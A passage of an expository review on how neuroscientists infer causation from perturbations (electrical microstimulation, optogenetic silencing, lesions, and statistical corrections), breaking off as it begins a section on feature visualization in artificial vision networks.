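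The pulse also makes all of these axons fire at almost the same moment, whereas neurons normally fire at times that depend on their separate inputs. The spikes then excite or inhibit further cells through synapses, the junctions between neurons. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (2023), Yun, Mishler and colleagues delivered single pulses of 5 to 50 microamps through electrode arrays in the motor cortex of three macaques. Neurons across the whole array fired, with delays of up to 12 milliseconds, and then typically fell silent for up to 150 milliseconds. In *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex* (2018), Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin saw activity in anaesthetized rats spread over a few millimetres after a single pulse. High-frequency trains produced a weaker and less widespread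 response than lower-frequency trains of the same duration, even though they contained more pulses.

An animal's behavior also affects its response to a pulse differently from its response to a natural stimulus. When a rat is moving a whisker, a touch on that whisker evokes less excitation in the cortex, and less of the inhibition that follows, than when the whisker is still. Butovas and Schwarz (2022), in *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex Are Dependent on Behavioral Context*, replaced the touch with a single electrical pulse. Three rats moved a whisker in search of a virtual object, and each contact with the object triggered the pulse. The early voltage signal that marks excitation was the same size whether or not the whisker was moving, but the later signal that marks inhibition fell by more than half during movement. Butovas and Schwarz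 suggest that the pulse drives the neurons to saturation, so movement can't reduce their excitation in the first few milliseconds as it usually does.

### Finding out which cells fired

Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009), in *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, found that even low currents activated a sparse, scattered set of neurons, some of them millimetres from the electrode tip. Researchers had previously pictured the active cells as a ball around the tip that grew with the current, but this was difficult to test because the stimulating current interferes with electrical recordings. Histed and colleagues instead used a microscope to locate each active cell by imaging calcium, which enters neurons when they fire. They concluded that the pulse probably acts directly on axons in a volume only tens of micrometres across, and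 that the cells that fire are the ones those axons belong to.

An electrode detects the spikes of nearby cell bodies most easily, but it stimulates nearby axons, which may belong to cells elsewhere. A researcher who records a neuron and then stimulates through the same electrode may therefore be wrong to attribute the effect to that neuron. Harvard Medical School's announcement of the study, *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain*, said that the work could lead scientists to reinterpret earlier research.

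The recording method also affects how widespread the activity appears. Tsai, Sawyer and colleagues (2017), in *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology*, describe two opposite errors. Equipment that misses many neurons can make widespread activity look confined. If the equipment cannot detect single spikes, as is often the case with calcium imaging, researchers may turn up the current until they see a response. The stronger current reaches more cells, so the activity looks widespread because of the method.

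To avoid both errors, Tsai and colleagues placed mouse retinas on a chip with 65,536 electrodes, each able to stimulate and record. A weak pulse made only one neuron fire, at the stimulated point. A moderate pulse also activated distant neurons, with a delay that grew steadily with distance, as it would if spikes were travelling backward along axons that passed near the electrode. Stronger pulses activated more of these distant cells. Precise stimulation is therefore possible, but in this experiment it required a low current, and confirming it required recordings from across the retina. Stimulating the retina may also be unusually likely to activate passing axons, since the axons of its output cells all run across it to the optic nerve, so the numbers cannot be applied to the cortex.

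Even if we knew where the active cells were, we would not know their type. Komarov, Malerba and colleagues (2019), in *Selective recruitment of cortical neurons by electrical stimulation*, used a model to estimate which types are activated by a single pulse from an electrode on the surface of the cortex. They placed each of 561 anatomical reconstructions of neurons, covering twelve main types, at many angles and depths below the electrode. For each placement, they calculated the activating function along the axon and checked whether it exceeded a threshold, which they set 20 times higher for axons without myelin. To count as activated, a myelinated axon also needed a gap in its myelin within the excited stretch.

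In this model, a pulse fired about 80% of the excitatory cells directly below the electrode in the cortex's fourth layer. It did not directly fire the thick-tufted cells of the fifth layer, which are the main output cells of the cortex. To affect other brain regions through these cells, a surface pulse would first have to excite cells that connect to them. The predictions depend heavily on anatomy that an experimenter cannot see. When Komarov and colleagues removed the myelin from the model's fourth-layer pyramidal cells, their chance of firing fell from about 80% to almost zero. The model also applies only to surface electrodes, whereas the motor experiments described below used electrodes deep in the cortex.

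Recording electrodes have a similar problem. They pick up spikes without directly showing what type of cell produced them, and, as in V1, they tend to miss quiet cells. In *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior*, Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues (2014) recorded the first neuron on each electrode's path through macaque motor cortex that fired steadily and stood out clearly from the others, generally without knowing which layer it was in. Rare types are also easy to miss. In 1967, researchers first described a type of retinal output cell that falls silent when contrast appears, but it has seldom been recorded since. Tsai and colleagues suggest that experimenters with few electrodes hardly ever came across these cells, whereas they recorded them routinely with their own array.

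The cells an electrode records from can differ from those it activates when it stimulates, and neither group is a random sample of the tissue. Optical stimulation can target one genetically chosen type of cell, which is one reason researchers have compared it with electrical stimulation in motor cortex.

### Half-second trains in motor cortex

The longest dispute over these uncertainties concerns motor cortex. Researchers traditionally mapped it with pulse trains shorter than about 50 milliseconds, which produce brief twitches. In *Complex movements evoked by microstimulation of precentral cortex* (2002), Michael Graziano and colleagues used half-second trains, roughly as long as a monkey's natural reach. Stimulating one site brought the hand to the mouth while the jaw opened. Other sites produced reaching, grasping or defensive postures. Stimulating each site moved the limb towards a particular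 final posture, wherever the limb started, and Graziano's group inferred that activity at a site specifies that posture as the limb's target.

Peter Strick objected the same year that such long, strong trains might activate tissue well beyond the electrode. Darcy Griffin and colleagues raised a different objection in *Hijacking cortical motor output with repetitive microstimulation* (2011). They found that a train replaced the existing muscle activity with a fixed pattern characteristic of the site. If the train had merely added to the cortex's own commands, the resulting activity would have varied with what the animal was already doing. On their account, the current pulses alone drive the neurons at the site, and the signals that normally control them no longer have any effect.

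If Griffin and colleagues are right, a constant final posture needs no instruction about posture. Imagine a joint with two muscles that act like springs. One pulls towards the angle θ₁ with stiffness *k*₁, and the other pulls towards θ₂ with stiffness *k*₂. The joint comes to rest where the pulls balance, at

θ = (*k*₁θ₁ + *k*₂θ₂)/(*k*₁ + *k*₂).

The formula does not include the starting angle, so any steady activation that fixes the two stiffnesses will bring the joint to the same final angle from any starting angle. This is true whether or not the brain ever uses that activation to choose a posture.

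Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation*, tested both the spread of activity and the movements. He stimulated the motor cortex of anaesthetized cats and recorded the activity of 8 to 12 forelimb muscles. He compared the responses to trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds at the same site, using a correlation that equals 1 if the muscles contract in the same proportions. The average correlation was 0.88 in 23 comparisons. Raising the current activated additional muscles, but lengthening the train did not. Capaday concluded that activity does not spread further during long trains than during short ones.

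Capaday also activated four sites in two cats with a drug that blocks local inhibition and sets off bursts of seizure-like activity. The muscle patterns matched those from electrical stimulation, with an average correlation of 0.90. This is good evidence that both methods reveal which muscles a site can drive. But the match also undermines the argument that long trains must stay local because the muscle pattern doesn't change. By Capaday's own figures, the bursts excite neurons within about 1.5 millimetres, while the current reaches only about 0.5 millimetres, so the pattern can stay almost the same even when much more cortex is excited. Seizure-like activity is also no more natural than a train of pulses, so the agreement does not show how the cat uses these sites.

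The movements looked natural from only one starting position. When the forelimb hung straight down, stimulation moved the paw along a fairly straight path that seemed purposeful. When Capaday placed the paw elsewhere before stimulating, it ended up in nearly the same place but followed curved paths that often reversed direction. For part of the way it was simply falling, whereas in natural movement muscles control the limb throughout. He concluded that Graziano's results may reveal a map of postures in motor cortex, but not a map of movements. The anaesthetic limits this conclusion, because ketamine stops information about limb position from reaching the cat's motor cortex, and an awake animal might correct the path.

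St-Arnault, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements in rats*, obtained a result that seems to conflict with Capaday's. At the two sites where they varied the length of the train, longer trains moved more joints, turning a simple twitch into a complex movement. But they measured joints and did not record muscle activity in the anaesthetized rats. The two results could both be correct, because some muscles cross two joints and a longer pull by the same muscles could move more of the leg.

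The two studies also disagree on how far the current reaches. A common rule is that the current *I* needed to excite a neuron grows with the square of its distance *r* from the electrode, so *I* = *Kr*². St-Arnault and colleagues estimated a radius of about 0.34 millimetres at 150 microamps, which makes *K* about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre. Capaday's estimate of 0.5 millimetres at 70 microamps makes *K* 280. For the same current, Capaday's value gives about twice the radius and ten times the volume of tissue. Neither estimate includes cells that the current reaches indirectly, through long axons or synapses.

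Overduin and colleagues asked whether the muscle patterns that stimulation evokes are related to what nearby neurons do in voluntary movement. Two macaques reached for objects, grasped them and carried them to another place while the team recorded 15 to 19 muscles. The team then described muscle activity as a sum of synergies, groups of muscles that contract together in fixed proportions:

muscle activity at time *t* ≈ *w*₁(*t*)**v**₁ + *w*₂(*t*)**v**₂ + …

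Each **v** lists the proportions for one synergy, and each *w* gives its strength at that moment. The team also broke down the muscle activity evoked by stimulation into synergies. In each monkey, six synergies from stimulation had counterparts in voluntary movement. For each recorded neuron, the team found the synergy whose strength most closely followed the neuron's firing. They then checked whether stimulation through the same electrode evoked that synergy most strongly.

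For 26 of 94 neurons, or 28%, the synergy that stimulation evoked most strongly matched the one that the neuron's firing favoured. The expected figure was 17% if each of the six synergies were equally likely to match by chance. Overduin and colleagues took this as evidence that stimulation and voluntary movement use some of the same machinery. The excess is statistically significant but small, and the 17% may be too low. In the monkey that supplied 83 of the neurons, three synergies were the most strongly evoked at the electrodes of 66 of them. If the neurons' firing favoured the same synergies to the same degree, chance would produce matches for at least 22% of the 83, compared with the 27% observed. The similarity between the synergies seen during stimulation and those seen during voluntary movement is better evidence of shared machinery, but it may arise in the spinal cord, which can produce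 coordinated muscle activity without the brain. For most neurons the synergies did not match, as expected if the current fires many cells other than the one recorded.

The rat study included a more direct test in behaving animals. In anaesthetised rats, St-Arnault and colleagues had found two complex leg movements, produced from neighbouring regions of the motor cortex. One movement carried the leg forward, and the other lifted it and then moved it slightly back. In five other rats walking on a treadmill, they stimulated each region just after the ankle muscle became active in each step. Stimulating the "forward" region pushed the foot up and forward, and stimulating the "backward" region raised it and shifted it back. At the highest current, the steps were 70% and 130% higher than normal, and the two directions differed by about 41 degrees.

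The evoked movements are therefore not merely products of anaesthesia, and they can combine with an ongoing natural movement. But the test used 40-millisecond trains, so it does not answer the objections to half-second trains. St-Arnault and colleagues had also chosen the electrodes by the movements evoked in passive rats. The experiment shows that those effects also occur during walking, but it does not show that a rat activates these regions when it needs to lift a leg. The team proposes recording from these regions while rats step over obstacles, and switching each region off to see whether the expected movement is impaired. The team also could not rule out that some sites that evoked the forward movement were in the neighbouring sensory cortex.

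Some evidence suggests that long trains of pulses act through circuits shaped by ordinary use. In *Sensorimotor restriction affects complex movement topography and reachable space in the rat motor cortex*, Budri, Lodi and Franchi (2014) kept one forelimb of each rat in a cast for 30 days. Half-second trains then evoked complex movements from fewer sites than in other rats. Fourteen days after the cast came off, the number of sites had recovered, but the paw still reached a smaller space. A month of disuse should have had little effect on the map of evoked movements if the current merely drove fixed connections to the muscles. However, changes in the spinal cord or weakened muscles could explain part of the loss.

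### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

The most persuasive microstimulation experiment was on vision. In the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey's visual cortex, most neurons respond best to one direction of motion, called their preferred direction, and neighbouring neurons tend to have similar preferred directions. For *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report the direction of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together while the rest moved at random, and the experimenters could make the task harder by having fewer dots move together. At each site they first measured the neurons' preferred direction, then had the monkey choose between that direction and its opposite. On randomly selected trials, they stimulated the site while the dots were visible, and the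 monkeys chose the preferred direction more often on those trials.

The form of this effect is important. Let *c* be the percentage of dots moving together, counted as positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one. A simple model of the monkey's choices is

*P*(preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(*bc* + *ms*)),

where *s* is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others, *b* is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and *m* is the effect of stimulation. Stimulating then has the same effect as adding *m*/*b* to *c*, which moves the whole curve sideways. If *b* is 0.1 and *m* is 1, for example, stimulation is worth an extra 10% of the dots moving in the preferred direction, and with purely random motion it raises the choice of that direction from 50% to 73%. A current that merely distracted the monkey would lower *b* and flatten the curve without favouring either direction.

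Salzman and colleagues could also predict the direction of the shift at each site from the recordings. A twitch or a flash of light caused by the current might bias a monkey towards one answer, but that bias would not change with the preferred direction from site to site. The monkeys were rewarded for reporting the actual motion of the dots, so they had nothing to gain from following the current.

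The unidentified cells matter less here than in motor cortex. Neighbouring MT neurons have similar preferences, so the experimenters did not need to know which of them fired. If the current also fired distant cells with unrelated preferences, their effects would tend to cancel out. The claim requires only that more activity in a group of cells counts as evidence for one direction, which can be true despite the unnatural timing of the spikes. The stimulation also combined with a visual signal that the monkey was using at the time, which makes it more likely that both acted through the same pathway. *Insights into cortical mechanisms of behavior from microstimulation experiments* (Histed, Ni and Maunsell, 2012) credits microstimulation with valuable evidence that specific neurons contribute to particular behaviours, and the MT experiment is a good example. However, the experiment does not identify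 the pathway, because the current may have excited axons arriving in MT as well as the neurons there. It also reveals little about how the brain reads the natural pattern of MT neurons' spikes.

Later experiments found similar shifts for faces and three-dimensional shape in the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area. However, recording and stimulation results do not always agree. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex and the Gloss Discrimination Behavior of the Monkey* describes an attempt to shift the perception of glossy surfaces in the same way. Stimulation changed the monkeys' judgements at some sites, but these sites did not exactly match those where the researchers had recorded gloss-selective neurons. The monkeys may have been judging something other than gloss, such as brightness or contrast. The mismatch could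 also arise if the current fired scattered cells through their axons.

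## Silencing and driving brain circuits with light

Optogenetics lets researchers control which types of cell they stimulate, which they cannot do with electrodes. They add the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, to an animal's neurons, often with a virus and a stretch of DNA that activates the gene only in certain types of cell. When light reaches the opsin, charged atoms cross the cell's membrane and either excite or inhibit the neuron, depending on the opsin. Nerve fibres passing through the lit area normally lack the opsin, so the light does not make them fire. Researchers can also silence an area indirectly by exciting its inhibitory neurons. The review *Light Up the Brain* describes an experiment that used this method in the motor cortex of mice.

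Control over cell type is imperfect. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used DNA that favours excitatory neurons. When they checked it in another monkey and a different area of cortex, 83 of 903 neurons with the opsin also had a marker of inhibitory neurons. The effects of light also spread through synapses. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found an opsin in about 31% of neurons in the motor cortex of rats, but about 69% of the cells they recorded there responded to light. They attributed the gap mostly to indirect activation, but their recordings also favoured responsive cells, many of which they detected only during stimulation.

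Even perfect targeting would leave the activity unnatural. A spot of light affects all the opsin-carrying cells it reaches at once, whereas a natural input excites only some of them. Silencing an area also suddenly removes an input that other areas normally receive, which can make the silenced area appear to have a function it does not have.

### Sudden silencing and permanent removal

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier lesion experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the team silenced the forelimb motor cortex in five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, the rats performed badly and their paw movements lost their usual form. The team estimated that the drug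 acted directly on much less tissue than the lesions had removed.

The researchers discovered the discrepancy partly by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy that part of the cortex with a toxin. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat could still press the lever correctly.

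Exciting the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill. In five other rats, the first press of the lever triggered a light that lasted either 50 milliseconds or one second. The same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat, but it disrupted the sequence.

To find out why, the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better mapped. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the song. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, which started singing again two days later, much as before. The team injected muscimol into Nif in five other birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Their syllables were similar in length to those of birds that had lost HVC. Injecting the drug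 slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song, so the degraded songs were probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

The birds with lesions had not sung on the first day, so nobody knew whether their songs had also been degraded at first. To find out, the team implanted electrodes in 11 birds and used current to destroy Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. These birds sang again after about 1.3 hours on average. Some of their early songs were severely degraded, and HVC's activity had a very different pattern even during songs that sounded normal. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the activity pattern was by the third, within the usual drift of the recordings. Across all the birds, HVC's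 activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the change, not the current itself.

Otchy and colleagues explained the recovery by modeling HVC as a chain. Each group of neurons excites the next, and all the groups also receive input from Nif. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and receives 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 8, so it stays silent and the song can stop there. If the neuron becomes more excitable and its threshold drops to 7, the chain works again without Nif. The connections between the groups determine the order of the song both before the loss of Nif and after the recovery.

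Neurons often adjust their excitability in this way to keep their activity near its usual level, a process called homeostasis. In the full model, removing Nif slowed the chain and often stopped it early, and homeostasis reversed both effects. After the lesions, the birds' songs also became slower and ended early more often, then recovered. This supports the model, though other mechanisms could also explain the recovery.

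The evidence from the rats is weaker. Nobody had mapped the circuit that controls the lever sequence, so the team could not record the disruption downstream. The team also waited at least five days before testing rats with lesions. The explanation for the rats therefore relies partly on the analogy with the birds.

Researchers have usually explained such discrepancies the other way round, arguing that a lesion understates what an area does because the brain has time to compensate, while sudden silencing shows the area's true role. *Light Up the Brain* takes this position on motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues chose learned skills so they could keep the animals from practising between the lesion and the test. The rats recovered the same individual movements they had used before, which is hard to explain as a new strategy.

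But a lesion can hide an area's contribution if another area can take over at once. *Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions, describes the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each produce rapid eye movements. Losing either one impairs an animal only temporarily, but losing both causes a lasting impairment.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues borrowed a distinction from genetics to describe their results. An area is instructive for a behaviour if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. It is permissive if the behaviour suddenly fails without its activity, even though the area supplies no such information or computation. A power supply is permissive for a radio in roughly this sense, except that a brain may learn to work without a permissive area.

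Nif appears to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but it may still be instructive for other behaviour. Young birds need it to learn songs by imitation, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever sequence.

Neither brief silencing nor a lesion can reliably distinguish an instructive role from a permissive one. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023) therefore silenced V1 in the same mice briefly, then for whole sessions, then briefly again. The mice licked a spout when they saw a small striped patch, and the team measured the contrast at which the mice began to detect it. Light silenced V1 on a third of the trials in the brief stages and throughout each daily session of about an hour in the lasting stage. In recordings from three mice, the light reduced V1's activity by about 83% when brief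 and 76% when continuous.

Brief silencing of V1 made the 13 mice much worse at detecting the patch, but they recovered during lasting silencing. When the team returned to brief silencing, the impairment came back on the first day. If V1 were merely permissive, the mice would have recovered because a downstream area had adjusted to working without it, and the return to brief silencing should have had little effect. The same would be true if the mice had permanently relearned the task with other circuits. Quintana and colleagues concluded that V1 is the default source of the information, and that mice use another source only while V1 is unavailable.

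One objection is that the downstream area might have adjusted to the silencing and then readjusted once V1 was active again between sessions. If so, the mice should have started each session of lasting silencing badly and improved as it went on. Instead, Quintana and colleagues found that the mice did about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. A fifth of an hour-long session is about 12 minutes, so this check could have missed an adjustment that took only a few minutes. However, when the team first switched from brief to lasting silencing halfway through a session, the mice did not clearly improve in the second half, which makes such a fast adjustment less likely.

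The paper is less clear about how quickly the mice recovered. According to its main text, on the first full day of lasting silencing the mice did significantly better than on briefly silenced trials and about as well as with V1 intact. The caption to the corresponding figure instead gives a significant difference from performance with V1 intact and none from briefly silenced trials. Either way, the impairment reappeared, which matters most for the argument.

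The result also shows that "instructive" can mean two things. Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive if it supplies something the system can't get elsewhere, but these mice could evidently get enough information about contrast without normal activity in V1. When Quintana and colleagues call V1 instructive, they mean that the animal ordinarily relies on it for this information. Their meaning is more useful for studying how the brain normally works, because having a backup does not make the usual source less important.

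Lesions can damage other areas too. When Quintana and colleagues removed V1 from seven mice, the animals recovered only partly over the following week, and many neurons had disappeared from the part of the thalamus that supplies V1. This damage could account for some of the lasting impairment. Lesions may also trigger compensation that silencing does not. In a study that Quintana and colleagues cite, mice recovered the ability to distinguish tones within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not during a similar period of continuous silencing with light. Long silencing is therefore an imperfect substitute for a lesion, and a failure to recover during silencing would be difficult to interpret.

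### A brief effect on judgements of motion

The microstimulation experiments on MT, described in the previous section, biased monkeys towards reporting the direction of motion that the stimulated neurons preferred. Fetsch and colleagues instead used a weak red light to suppress a small group of MT neurons with similar preferences while two monkeys judged whether moving dots were going left or right. On half of the trials, the monkeys could choose a smaller but certain reward instead of judging the direction. They did this more often when the motion was weak, so the choice provided a measure of their confidence.

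The suppression was expected to bias the monkeys against the neurons' preferred direction, and it did on trials in which activity near the light fell by more than 45%. On those trials, the effect on the monkeys' choices was equivalent to removing about 2.1% of the dots moving in the preferred direction, and their confidence shifted in the same direction by a similar amount. But most individual sessions showed no reliable effect when analysed as a whole.

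The effect faded over time. In the first 500 trials of the longer sessions, the bias was equivalent to 3.5% of the dots, but later it was only 0.7%, which was not statistically significant. It faded even though the light, on average, suppressed activity more in the later trials (by 40%) than in the early ones (by 28%). Within those first 500 trials, the bias was equivalent to 4.7% of the dots when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, and it almost disappeared on longer trials.

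Short and long trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not have known at the start of a trial which kind it was. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that downstream circuits detect the suppressed activity as abnormal and start relying on other neurons, at first only after a few hundred milliseconds and later from the start of each trial. Learning from rewards is an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys earned about 4% more on trials with the light and so had no reason to correct the bias.

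The analysis has weaknesses. The team noticed the fading while collecting the data, and for most analyses used only trials in which activity fell by at least 25%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Because activity also varies naturally, this cutoff could by itself favor trials on which the monkey was less likely to choose the preferred direction. To check this, the team selected trials without light on which activity was equally low, and found a much smaller bias. The difference between short and long trials was clear for confidence but only marginally significant for choices.

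If the fading is real, any experiment in which silencing seems to do nothing could have missed a real effect. Neuroscientists have abundant evidence that MT contributes to judgements of motion, but someone unaware of this who showed the monkeys only long displays, or analysed only whole sessions, could easily have concluded that these neurons were irrelevant. (Language models can also compensate for ablation.) In one of the same monkeys, the effect of microstimulation did not fade during the session. The brain may adapt more readily to missing activity than to added activity, but the two experiments also used different methods, so the comparison is inconclusive.

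### What a random perturbation can establish

Randomizing neural activity supports causal conclusions only about the neurons that the experimenter randomizes. In a hypothetical experiment from Jazayeri and Afraz, light randomly changes the firing of neurons in area A that send signals to area B. If the firing in B and the animal's behaviour both change, then A affects both. B may still not affect the behaviour, because A might influence the behaviour through a third area.

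Even the conclusion about A needs some caution, because the experimenter controls the light directly but the firing only indirectly, and the same light can have different effects in different trials. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore think that the strength of a causal claim about firing depends on how tightly the experimenter controls the firing.

How to interpret a perturbation also depends on whether it keeps activity on the natural manifold. According to Jazayeri and Afraz, if a perturbation stays on the manifold of the chosen neurons and changes the behaviour as predicted, the experimenter can look for a smaller group of neurons that produces the same effect. If it has no effect, either the neurons' activity accompanies the behaviour without causing it, or the experimenter must control more neurons. If a perturbation leaves the manifold but still has the predicted effect, this suggests that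 the unnatural part of the activity did not matter. If it leaves the manifold and has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because there are too many possible reasons.

A random perturbation is very likely to push neural activity off the manifold, into patterns that do not normally occur. Suppose the activity of *N* neurons naturally varies along only *k* directions, which form a flat surface. On average, *k*/*N* of a random perturbation's squared length lies along that surface. With 1,000 neurons and 10 natural directions, that share is 1%, so the part of the perturbation along the surface is only about a tenth as long as the whole.

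Researchers can improve these odds by stimulating neurons whose activity normally rises together, as in the MT experiments, or by choosing which connections to stimulate. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment on rats that judged the pitch of sounds. Stimulating the auditory cortex indiscriminately made the rats less accurate, but stimulating only its connections to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, biased their choices according to the pitch that the stimulated neurons responded to most strongly.

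The timing of brain activity can be unnatural even when each momentary pattern is normal. Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, a brain area in songbirds, which made it go through its normal patterns of activity more slowly. The song also slowed but kept its overall form. This was good evidence that HVC controls the song's timing, which silencing HVC could not have shown as directly.

An animal can also learn to use an unnatural pattern of activity. In *Amplified cortical neural responses as animals learn to use novel activity patterns* (Akitake, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), mice learned to release a lever when light excited neurons in V1. The light activated neurons regardless of what each responded to in ordinary vision, although earlier recordings suggested that it raised their firing rates without strongly synchronizing their spikes. In four mice whose neurons the team imaged, the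 light power needed for detection fell by about 62% over six sessions, while V1's response to the same light grew by a factor of about 1.7. The response did not grow in control mice that received similar light without having to detect it.

Training an animal to report a perturbation can therefore change the circuit the researcher is trying to study. The experiment still shows what the cortex can learn to do with new activity, which was its purpose. But after long training, the size of the response is a poor guide to how the circuit would have responded beforehand.

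### Reaching and the task-related subspace

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, studied which changes in neural activity matter for movement. They used both light and electric current to perturb the motor cortex of monkeys during reaches. From recordings, they identified a task-related subspace, a small set of directions in which the population's activity changed as the monkey reached. Stimulation altered the reaches only to the extent that it moved activity within this subspace.

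For example, suppose the movement depends only on the sum of two neurons' firing rates. Raising both rates by 3 increases the sum by 6 and changes the movement. Raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves the sum and the movement unchanged, even though each neuron's rate has changed just as much as before. The second change lies in the behavioural null-space. In a real circuit, the connections between neurons could later turn such a change into one that affects the movement, so the researcher also has to follow what happens after the stimulation.

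Electrical and optical stimulation engaged these dynamics differently, so the number of spikes a perturbation adds is not enough to predict its effect on behaviour. Strong stimulation of an area essential to the reach may still have a weak effect if it mostly changes activity in directions irrelevant to the movement. O'Shea and colleagues could distinguish this case from one in which the area is not essential, because they recorded the population while they perturbed it. Most of the experiments in the previous section gave only a stimulation site and a resulting movement, which is not enough to make this distinction.

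### What natural recordings leave undetermined

Given all these problems, it might seem better simply to record natural activity and fit a model to it. But different circuits can produce the same natural activity. Let **x** be a list of the firing rates of two neurons, measured relative to their averages, and suppose that the circuit changes them from one moment to the next according to

**x**(*t* + 1) = *A***x**(*t*),

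where the matrix *A* describes how much each neuron's activity affects itself and the other. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* recommends perturbing **x** and watching how the circuit responds as a way to learn about *A*.

Here are two possible circuits:

*A*₁ = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.9] and *A*₂ = [0.45, 0.45; 0.45, 0.45].

In the first two-neuron circuit, the neurons do not affect each other. In the second, each neuron affects the other as strongly as it affects itself. If natural inputs always give both neurons the same activity, the circuits behave identically, because both turn (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.9). Exciting only the first neuron immediately distinguishes the circuits, because (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0) in the first and (0.45, 0.45) in the second.

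Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with larger models in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They fitted recurrent networks, in which neurons feed signals back to one another, to recordings of neural activity. They then tested whether the networks could predict the effects of optogenetic perturbations not used in the fitting. The generic networks that most researchers use predicted these effects poorly, so fitting the natural activity had not determined the circuit that produced it.

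Predictions improved when the models included some biological facts, such as spiking neurons and separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory cells with structured connections. Researchers can therefore use other knowledge about the brain to fill in some of what natural recordings leave undetermined, but they still need perturbations to test the added assumptions. Such a test shows how well a model predicts the perturbed states, and only indirectly how well it describes ordinary activity.

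### Separating neurons that respond to the same light

Perturbations can also lead researchers to infer the wrong circuit if the light affects many neurons at once. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to a pulse of light, but only B connects to neuron C. The light is on in half of the trials. A and B each fire with a probability of 80% when it is on and 10% when it is off, independently of each other apart from the shared light. C fires with a probability of 60% if B has fired and 10% otherwise. A researcher who compares trials will find that C fired in about 46% of those in which A fired and 21% of those in which A did not. A seems to excite C because the light tends to make A and B fire on the same trials.

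Randomizing the light does not fix this, because it does not randomize A separately from B. Comparing only trials with the light on would work in this simple example, but in a real brain, other inputs that A and B share can still make them fire together on those trials.

Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) proposed a statistical correction in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*. It uses the refractory period, a short time after each spike during which a neuron cannot fire again. If a pulse of light arrives just after A has fired, A cannot respond, but B usually can. When the timing of A's last spike is effectively random, these pulses provide a natural comparison in which the light is the same and only A's response is missing. A's effect on C is then approximately

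(*C*₁ − *C*₀)/(*A*₁ − *A*₀),

where *A*₁ and *C*₁ are the probabilities that A and C fire in response to a pulse when A is able to fire, and *A*₀ and *C*₀ are the same probabilities when A is refractory. In the example, C responds to 50% of pulses in both cases, so the numerator is zero and the false connection disappears. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate.

A's last spike may be related to C's activity, as when A and C share an input. To reduce this error, Lepperød and colleagues combine the method with difference in differences, another method from economics, which compares changes around the pulse and so removes pre-existing differences. In simulated networks, the combined method estimated connections better than simple comparisons did. It can still go wrong when A and B often fire together just before a pulse, because both are then refractory and their effects are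 again hard to separate. It also needs a lot of data, since only a small proportion of pulses arrive during a given neuron's refractory period.

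## Synthesized images for interpreting vision networks

Researchers know every weight in an artificial network, so they can calculate how a small change to any pixel of an image would affect a unit's activation. Feature visualization uses these calculations to build an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Researchers then infer from the image what the unit detects. Many accounts of how vision networks work depend on these synthesized images, although in ordinary use the units respond to photographs.

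### How feature visualization works

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, described the version of the method that later experiments tested. The procedure starts with an image of random noise. A computer runs the image through the network and calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel value increased slightly. It then adjusts every pixel a little to raise the activation and repeats the calculation on the new image.

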